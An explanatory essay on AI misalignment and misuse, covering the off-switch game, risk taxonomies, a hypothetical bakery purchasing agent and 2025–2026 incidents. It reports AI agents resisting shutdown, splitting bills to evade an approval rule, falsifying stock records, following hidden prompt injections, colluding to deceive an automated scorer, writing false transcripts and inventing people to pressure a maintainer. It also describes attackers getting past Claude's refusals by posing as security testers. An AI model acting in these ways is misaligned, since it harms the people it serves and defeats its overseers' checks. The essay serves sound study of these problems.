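They therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A system might develop a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. Trade can go on indefinitely, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained from an attack, which can happen only once.

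This calculation treats a trade in the distant future as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would, in general, just mean that more of them were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, then even an endless series is worth

$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

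This exceeds 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With a discount of 1% per trade, the total never exceeds 300, and attacking remains the better choice. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as a discount. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts, so the discount on each might be tiny. But their argument would be weakest when people expected AI to become much stronger soon, because people might then doubt that trade would last.

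They acknowledge that an AI could become so powerful that it had no reason to trade, but reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because the more capable side gains by spending its time on what it does best. They also argue that war is destructive. If it destroyed a fifth of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, and both would prefer any division that gave them more than that. But peace might still be bad for people. If an AI had a 95% chance of winning a war that destroyed only 5% of resources, it could expect about 90% from fighting, so any settlement it preferred to war would leave people with less than a tenth.

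Property would also give an AI the means to become dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let an AI keep its rights only as long as it did not use its wealth to become more able to harm people, and they would deny it rights to improve itself, copy itself or keep its affairs private. Other critics worry that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances rights against one another and could allow people to switch off an AI with rights if they followed a fair procedure. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes that AI systems should own their files and the computing power they need, considers the objection that a superintelligent system might keep such an agreement at first and break it later. One of its answers is that AI systems would also need the agreement to protect them from each other. They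 might, however, agree on rules among themselves that did not protect people.

Even if trade becomes more valuable than war, each side should still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein recognize that contracts would turn the prisoner's dilemma into this kind of game, which is the problem Schelling described. They hope legal rights would signal that people intend to cooperate, but their proposal doesn't remove the fear of being attacked.

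The model also treats all people as one player and all AI systems as another, although a company and its customers may want different things from the same system. Salib and Goldstein defend this as a standard simplification and note that identical copies of one AI might act as one. They admit that other payoffs would produce a different game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, so their results show what might work in a bad case but don't show how likely that case is.

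### Resisting shutdown without fear

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-preservation would help a machine achieve almost any goal, so it could resist shutdown without fearing or hating anyone. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it has been switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including staying in operation and acquiring resources.

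This explanation predicts different behaviour from the film plot. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has no reason to resist being switched off afterwards, while a frightened robot would still have one. A promise to restart it tomorrow might calm a frightened robot but wouldn't satisfy one that has to deliver the coffee today. If the coffee robot can disable the switch, it also has no special reason to harm people, though it might if they got in the way.

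The argument applies to systems that choose whatever action best serves a lasting goal, but it doesn't show that any particular system does this. A system might also have other aims, such as following instructions, that outweigh its reason to keep running. Some people have argued that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone programmed it to preserve itself. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* to examine these informal arguments and study what would give a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone.

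In their game, a robot has a plan. It can switch itself off, carry out the plan at once without letting the person stop it, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the robot plans to delete a batch of old company files. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this would benefit the company by 10 and a 40% chance that it would harm the company by 10, because someone still needs the files. Acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ and the robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

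Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the robot's incentive to wait as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

Here $U$ is the plan's value to the person and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows it. The first term is the average value of waiting, and the second is the value of the robot's best choice without asking. In the example, $\Delta$ is $6 - 2 = 4$. They prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

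But people make mistakes, so the last column of this table shows the value of waiting for a person who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a person who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With this fallible person, the robot should wait if it is 60% confident in its plan but not if it is 90% confident. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, a robot that favours its plan should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off remains. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show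 the child a big red off switch.

Trouble begins when a machine wrongly assumes that it knows better than its operators. In *2001*, HAL blames its mistaken fault report on human error and trusts its own judgement completely. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want. But a robot made as uncertain as possible would be of little use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

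The original game also has only one round, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of new information. If the robot had another way to learn what the person wanted, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

The result also depends on the robot's goal being to do what is best for the person. Suppose faulty training has instead given it the goal of deleting files, so that it gains 10 from every deletion whatever the company needs. Acting at once is worth 10, while waiting for a perfect judge is worth only 6, because the person will stop it 40% of the time. This robot has a reason to disable the switch, and making it less certain of what the company wants won't change that.

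## How to tell misuse from a system pursuing its own goals

A company that finds its files gone may not know at first whether a saboteur told an AI system to delete them or faulty training gave the system a reason to do it unasked. The loss is the same either way, so investigators have to find the cause. Researchers have classified such causes in several ways that conflict on some common cases.

### Four ways to classify the risks

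Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. Their four groups are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks are harms that arise when many people, organizations or AI systems affect one another, and that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or one system's training.

Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by the reason for the harm. They call an output misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic" reason, one that is present in the system or its training and that its designers would not endorse. If a system turns down loan applications because they come from a minority group, the reason is intrinsic, even if the system can't put it into words. An "extrinsic" reason lies in circumstances the system knew nothing about. If a system tells a normally funny joke about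 death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, they count that as a mistake. Misalignment in this sense includes a lot of behaviour that few people would call rogue.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliability, so a system that evades its operators is in the same group as one that gets a sum wrong. Shah and colleagues would separate the two. They also treat loss of control as structural when AI gradually takes over political and economic responsibilities without any single system being at fault.

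*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collects 1,725 potential risks from earlier documents and aims to classify them by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system's release. It codes 1,480 of the risks this way. The documents gave too little information to code another 136. The scheme allows for an AI system that causes harm intentionally, but it works less well for harm with two causes, such as when a thief picks the victim and an AI agent picks the method.

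The structural category draws heavily on *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts had mostly written about intentional misuse and accidental failures. As the research organization GovAI points out in its summary of the article, AI's possible effects on nuclear deterrence fit neither category. If AI made it easy to find an enemy's submarines, each government would have more reason to fear a surprise attack, and so more reason to strike first, even if every system worked as intended and nobody misused one.

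The last column of the table applies each scheme to an AI agent that breaks a rule although nobody asked it to.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Groups | An agent that breaks a rule unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Who has bad intent, if anyone | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Misalignment, or a mistake if the agent lacked information |
| Bengio and colleagues | Kind of risk | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Malfunction |
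| *The AI risk repository* | Cause, intent and timing | Combinations of the three | Caused by AI after release, with the intent open to argument |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident or surrounding conditions | Misuse, accidents, structure | Accident, or structure if competition led the company to skimp on safeguards |

The schemes also differ over whose intent matters. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as going against the developer's intent. If a government builds a system to persecute its critics and the system does so, neither definition applies, because the government is the developer and intended the harm. The case would count as misuse under a definition that requires only that someone used AI to cause harm on purpose.

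Negligence is hard to place too. A company that skips a safety test doesn't want anyone to get hurt, but it isn't innocent. On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* placed negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that calling something an accident need not excuse anyone, since people describe the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah and colleagues say that their four groups overlap and leave gaps.

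In the UN panel's September 2026 brief, "loss of control" means that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The term covers both misuse and misalignment, so it does not identify the cause. An agent misaligned by faulty training is still under control if its operators can always halt it. Stopping an agent once, however, doesn't show that people can do so reliably, as the panel notes about the incident it examined.

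### What a goal can be without a mind

A machine can have "a goal of its own" in a sense that doesn't require consciousness, though many people hear the phrase as a claim that it is conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) argues that people can often predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and will choose a good move. For Dennett, if that assumption reliably predicts the computer's behaviour, we can say that it wants to win, whatever is or isn't going on inside it.

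By this test, even a rock can have a goal, since one that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as though it wanted to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this rock to explain a stricter test, under which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. A profit-maximizing firm is an agent because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

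Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, with cheese on the left or right square. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of reaching the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

If it goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is only 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. Now suppose the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Its chance is now 0.30 if it sets off to the right and 0.70 if it sets off to the left. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left once it has had time to learn about the ice, while a mouse acting out of habit will keep setting off to the right.

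Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The experimenters change one condition at a time, such as the ice or the usual place of the cheese, and record whether the mouse's rule for choosing a direction changes. Their algorithm uses the results of many such experiments to identify which events are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve. The experimenters don't need to ask what the mouse feels or know beforehand that it likes cheese.

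The answer can depend on what counts as the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so by this test the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that produced it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about AI systems trained by reward. Once training ends, such a system usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, so it is the training process as a whole that is goal-directed. Today's AI agents are harder to judge because many can read new information while they work. An agent that reads that a button now does something else may well press a different one, and would then pass the test without further training.

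Passing the test shows that an aim guides the system, but not whose aim it is. An agent that books the cheapest flight and switches airlines when fares change passes easily, and the aim is its user's. People who call an aim the system's own may mean that nobody assigned it, or that it lasts from one task to the next. These two meanings explain part of the disagreement over the incidents of 2026. The UN panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, found that OpenAI's agents had pursued "a goal that developers had not assigned", while Narayanan and Kapoor saw little evidence of persistent goals. They can both be right, because a goal that nobody assigned may not last beyond a single task.

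### Four questions for any case

Since labels such as "misuse" leave so much open, it helps to ask about the parts of a case separately:

1. Who chose the end?
2. Who chose the means?
3. Would the person in charge have stopped the act if informed?
4. Does the behaviour recur with other users?

The first two questions separate what the schemes above often combine. The third separates acts that someone wanted from acts that were only done on someone's behalf. It has to cover the rightful owner and the developer as well as the person in charge, because the person in charge of a stolen account is a thief, who would not stop the act. The fourth helps show whether the cause is one user or the system.

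A hypothetical bakery chain shows how the questions work. It buys supplies through an AI agent that a software company sells to many businesses. The chain requires a manager to approve any purchase above €5,000.

In the first version, a thief steals an employee's password and tells the agent to order coffee machines at the bakery's expense and have them delivered to his garage.

In the second case, a baker honestly asks for a €9,000 oven by Friday. The manager is on holiday. The agent knows the rule but persuades the seller to bill the oven as two €4,500 purchases, so that neither needs approval.

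In the third case, a baker asks an AI agent to buy a €3,000 mixer. A fraudster's web page offers one and contains instructions, in white text on a white background, for any AI agent to pay the full price in advance. The agent pays, and no mixer arrives.

In the fourth case, without anyone asking it to, the agent keeps ordering flour although the storeroom is full, and it alters the stock records to show empty shelves. The software company had rewarded it for completed orders during training.

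| Version | Who chose the end? | Who chose the means? | Would the person in charge have stopped it? | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | The thief | Mostly the thief | The thief would not, but the bakery and the software company would | Only with users who ask for something similar |
| Split bill | The baker | The agent | The manager would, and the baker probably would | Probably, wherever a rule stands in the way of an order |
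| Hidden text | The baker chose the mixer, and the fraudster chose to take the money | The fraudster, through the agent | Yes | With users whose agents read the page |
| Unwanted flour | Nobody, though the company chose the reward | The agent | Yes | Yes, with users who have given it quite different tasks |

The stolen password is misuse, which fits the picture of AI as a weapon, and the unwanted flour is misalignment, which fits the picture of AI as an agent with its own aim, but the two cases in between fit neither picture.

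Neither the baker nor the agent meant harm in the case of the split bill. The agent bought the oven the baker wanted, so it had no private agenda, but it used a method the bakery had forbidden. Small changes to the story would move it into a different group. If nobody had told the agent about the approval rule, Shah and colleagues would probably call the split bill a mistake, because the agent would have lacked information. If the baker had said "by Friday, and I don't care how", he would share the blame for the method. An investigator therefore needs to know the agent's instructions and what the baker typed, as well as what happened to the money.

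A fraudster, not the customer, is responsible for the hidden text. Security researchers call such attacks prompt injections, which The Indian Express describes as hidden instructions in web pages, documents or other material that an agent processes. It is unclear whether the fraudster counts as a "user" in Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse. *The AI risk repository* would presumably attribute the harm to a human acting intentionally, which is true but leaves out how the agent came to follow a stranger's instructions.

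Vetting customers would not help here, since the baker is honest, and training the agent to be more obedient could make it easier to fool. Mihai Christodorescu, a research scientist at Google, and colleagues treat the security of agents as a "systems problem" in a paper cited by The Indian Express. They argue that developers should build the surrounding software on the assumption that the model can make mistakes or be manipulated. If the bank had asked an employee to confirm every first payment to a new account, it could have saved the bakery its money, whatever the agent had read. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise recommend robustness, control methods and especially good governance against misuse, because alignment alone may not prevent it.

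Kenton and colleagues' test is most useful in the case of the unwanted flour, because an ordinary bug could also have produced the false stock records. Engineers could change the software so that an empty shelf in the records no longer triggers an order, and let the agent learn of the change. A bug would keep producing false records, but an agent that had altered the records to place orders would stop altering them and might look for another way to place orders.

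The third and fourth questions are harder to answer in practice because people tend to say afterwards that they would have stopped whatever went wrong. Written rules and earlier decisions are better evidence than their word. If the bakery's manager had quietly accepted split bills for years, her objection to this one would be weak evidence that she would have stopped it.

Recurrence is easy to miss if the behaviour is rare. If the agent falsifies records in 1% of tasks, someone who tests 50 tasks has a 60% chance ($0.99^{50}$) of seeing nothing wrong. They would need to test about 300 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The bakery cannot run such a test on other firms' accounts, and the software company may see only its own customers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* notes that no single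 organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Even if the behaviour does recur, that doesn't prove misalignment, because the hidden text could trick thousands of agents in one afternoon.

### When nobody chose the harm

The thief is to blame for the coffee machines, but it's less obvious who is to blame for the flour. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the idea that people can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behavior. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition because the machine follows a design, and its operator meets it by following the manual. A machine that learns acts on rules that nobody wrote and that people may be unable to read. If neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, Matthias argued, neither can fairly be blamed, and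 the machine can't be blamed either. Society must then give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

One reply is that people can be responsible for harm they could not predict in detail. The owner of an aggressive dog doesn't know whom it will bite, or when, but he knows that it may bite someone. Similarly, the software company could not have predicted the false stock records, but it could have known that rewarding completed orders might lead to orders nobody needed. Shah and colleagues call this kind of failure specification gaming and describe it as very common. The system satisfies a flawed measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. A company that trained an agent this way and did not check for the problem was careless, and people are often blamed for harm caused by carelessness.

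Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), answered Matthias differently, arguing that whether a gap opens depends more on human choices than on how complex the technology is. People decide whether to release a machine they can't predict, and they can decide in advance who will answer for it. For example, the software company's contract could require it to pay the bakery for every order that a customer had not requested.

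Under liability of this sort, a company may have to pay even though it took every reasonable care. The victim then gets compensation, but the gap in blame remains because nobody has done wrong. The law is also hard to apply. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes and criticizes the UN panel's brief, which says that liability for advanced AI raises hard questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and what to do about losses too large for one firm to cover. Cause is already hard to settle in the bakery example, because the company that sold the agent might have built it on another company's model, and the bakery might have given the agent permission to edit the stock records. Each could blame the others.

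Matthias's argument is strongest when nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm, and such cases become rarer as people learn how these systems fail. A company that sold a flour-hoarding agent in 2004 might have had the excuse that it couldn't have foreseen the harm, which it would not have in 2026.

### Whether to speak of tools or of agents

Critics argue that talk of AI goals helps companies escape responsibility. In *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017), Johnson and Mario Verdicchio used the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the error of looking only at the machine and overlooking the designers, managers, owners and users without whom it would do nothing. A reader who learns that "the agent falsified the stock records" may never ask who decided to reward it for orders.

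Tucker and colleagues make the same criticism of the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach. They argue that the system did what it was built to do, because it had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and few effective rules against harmful shortcuts. They object to phrases such as "agent activity caused Artifactory to fail", which blame a program and leave out the company that ran it. The panel says it uses words such as "goal", "seek" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, without implying a humanlike mind. But Tucker and colleagues find that the brief later goes further, for example by saying that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. In their view, what agents write while working shows only which words are plausible given their training and the preceding text, so nobody should infer motives from it.

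Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes a related objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute. She said that people who talk of "rogue" AI lack the skills to distinguish autonomy from a faulty reward function in a system doing an assigned task.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that this language can also enter official definitions. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". In 2023 it changed this to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 kept the new wording but described such systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which at least implies a designer.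 The UN panel's July 2026 definition mentions neither objectives nor design and describes systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio acknowledges that the same UN report elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, but he thinks the definition undermines that statement.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue for treating AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They doubt that training a model to behave well can prevent much misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or trying to steal passwords, so they would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. As for misaligned systems, they expect companies to give an AI system important work only after it has proved reliable in less important work. This rule is sensible, but the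 agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them, and one of the models involved had not yet been released.

These critics are right that a sentence with an AI system as its subject can hide a company's role. But the claim that a system did "exactly what it was built to do" is false in the flour case if it means that the system did what its developers wanted, because the software company never wanted the agent to hoard flour. The claim is true if it means that the system did what its training and circumstances encouraged, which is also a fair description of misalignment. Khlaaf's faulty reward function is likewise a standard explanation of how a system comes to pursue the wrong aim. The evidence for such an aim does not have to come from what an agent writes about itself, since Kenton and colleagues' test examines how behaviour changes when circumstances do.

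The change in the OECD's definition is also easier to defend than Salvaggio allows. If a system is trained to collect a coin but learns to go to the coin's usual place instead, it has an objective that no human defined, and the 2019 wording does not describe it well. His complaint is stronger against the UN panel's version, which mentions neither the objective nor the designer.

Calling AI a tool can also hide the AI's own role in causing harm. When a tool does harm, people usually look for a careless or malicious user, or for a broken part. In the case of the split bill, they would suspect the baker. He signed in and asked for the oven, and the log shows two bills just under the limit, which an auditor would expect from an employee committing fraud. He could lose his job despite being innocent, unless someone considers that the agent might have chosen to split the bill.

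Treating misalignment as an ordinary defect can also lead to the wrong repair. According to the UN panel's brief, as quoted by Common Dreams, a system that fails through ignorance or random error often improves when its developers make it more competent. If a system's actions consistently serve an unwanted goal, more competence can make matters worse. A software company that mistook the false stock records for a slip might install a more capable model, which could falsify them more convincingly.

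Describing what a system did does not require excusing its maker. Anita Gurumurthy, executive director of IT for Change, told The Indian Express that the Hugging Face breach was less a security problem than "a misalignment problem on OpenAI's side". Even the disclaimer in the UN panel's brief, which Tucker and colleagues quote as evidence of the brief's bad habits, attributes goal-directed behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment. An accident report on the bakery could state that the agent altered the records to place more orders, that the software company had rewarded it for orders, and that the bakery had let it edit the records without review.

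## Misuse and unauthorized action in the incidents of 2025 and 2026

Most of what outsiders know about real incidents comes from the organizations that built or ran the systems, or from investigators they let in. These organizations can read what a user typed and what the system did next, which makes it easier to tell whether the user or the system chose the goal and the methods, but they also have an interest in what is concluded.

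### People who used AI to spy and steal

In September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its model Claude for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

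People chose the targets and decided when to move from studying a network to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators lied to it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing a client's defences, and they divided the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Claude worked much faster than people could have, but it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work either, so the operators had to check its results.

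This is misuse, even though Claude chose many of the steps, because the spies were in charge and had no wish to stop it. Anthropic banned the accounts as it identified them over the following ten days. It might have acted sooner if its monitoring had connected the small jobs earlier.

It is unclear how autonomous the attack was. Anthropic calls it the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", yet people approved every major escalation. The description fits the hours of work but not the important decisions. Anthropic estimated the AI's share of the work from the number and speed of requests. Outsiders can't check that estimate because Anthropic named no victims, and the operators may have done other work that Anthropic couldn't see because it didn't pass through Claude.

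A year later, Anthropic published a report on misuse cases it had found between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Indian Express, AI agents carried out the attacks in most of the report's cyber operations, while people mainly set targets and reviewed results. One group, whose activity Anthropic considers consistent with public reporting on the Russian-linked Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organizations, including military intelligence and government agencies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Other users ran fake dating apps to defraud people or built systems to monitor dissidents.

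These users also chose their own goals. Anthropic says it stopped each operation it describes. Almost none of the cases involved its most advanced models, so restricting only those models would not have prevented most of them. The report doesn't show how common such misuse is, because Anthropic picked some of the most novel cases rather than typical ones.

Banning accounts works only if the attackers depend on a company's service. Kurir's Serbian article *Zašto su AI agenti opasniji od običnih četbotova* describes a theft of government documents from Tajikistan that Reuters reported on 11 November 2026. The security company CloudSek found that a group linked to Kazakhstan had obtained more than 2,000 documents related to Tajik national security. The group instructed an AI agent, which planned the next steps, wrote the programs it needed and recorded the results. Kurir stresses that the agent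 was following the attackers' instructions and had not decided on its own to attack a government.

The attackers ran their agent with Hermes, an open-source framework. If a company hosted the agent's model, it could have closed the attackers' account. If the group ran the model on its own computers, only better security at the Tajik institutions could have prevented the theft. The group's link to Kazakhstan rests on CloudSek's analysis.

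### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a short piece of data, called a flag. The agents were told they would fail if they got the flag any other way, and nobody asked them to target Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and used AI tools to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

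ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible because the program can't be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages on a server OpenAI had provided for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

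By then the agents had found a way to work out the flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They were seeking information at Hugging Face that would help them fool it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

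OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how an agent got its flag. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

Many agents recognized that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that the task was impossible and that its peers were joining in, and concluded, "We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

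OpenAI chose the agents' original goal, but the agents also took on aims that had little to do with their own tasks. Some risked or accepted failure so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Some took orders from agents that had no authority over them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. OpenAI trains some agents to work together and believes this training led to the unauthorized cooperation.

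OpenAI could have prevented the break-in at several points. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could have left out these unsolved tasks or given agents an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible. One of its teams had also noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related server failure in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing, and the agents soon regained internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That report, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), also states that the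 safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but OpenAI had tested the models with weaker safeguards.

The test instructions are good evidence that OpenAI would have stopped the attack if it had known about it, but its decision to resume testing suggests that it did not try very hard to find out.

### What the Hugging Face investigation leaves open

OpenAI and the outside investigators differ slightly about the motive. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on the agents' attempts to understand the scorer. Searching for solutions is a form of cheating, but the agents were also trying to deceive the scorer, which, as far as they could tell, was a form of supervision. At least 96 transcripts contain false records of what an agent did. All the examples the investigators found were small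 tests of the technique, and they saw little sign that the agents meant to deceive people.

Both accounts of the motive depend heavily on what the agents wrote, which critics such as Tucker and colleagues don't accept as evidence of motives. The agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion, since they worked hard to defeat a check they could have ignored. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could apply Kenton and colleagues' test for goals by telling the agents that a flag was enough to pass and seeing whether they still attacked Hugging Face. But the investigators couldn't run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

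Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI in other ways too. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, although they say they disclosed in it any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They did much of their analysis with one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on. They warn that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticized OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

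The investigation did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, but other disclosures suggest it was. In September, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed an earlier episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years.

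On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over its testing. According to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, although it had made only 27 such incidents public. The total depends on what counts as losing control. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says every large AI developer faces such risks.

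### Fake identities in a British test

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models as agents on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a piece of protected data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, across 10 of the 122 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure one of the maintainers to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

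Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about 21%, and in one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The models may differ in how often they act without authorization, but most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, so they amount to far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence.

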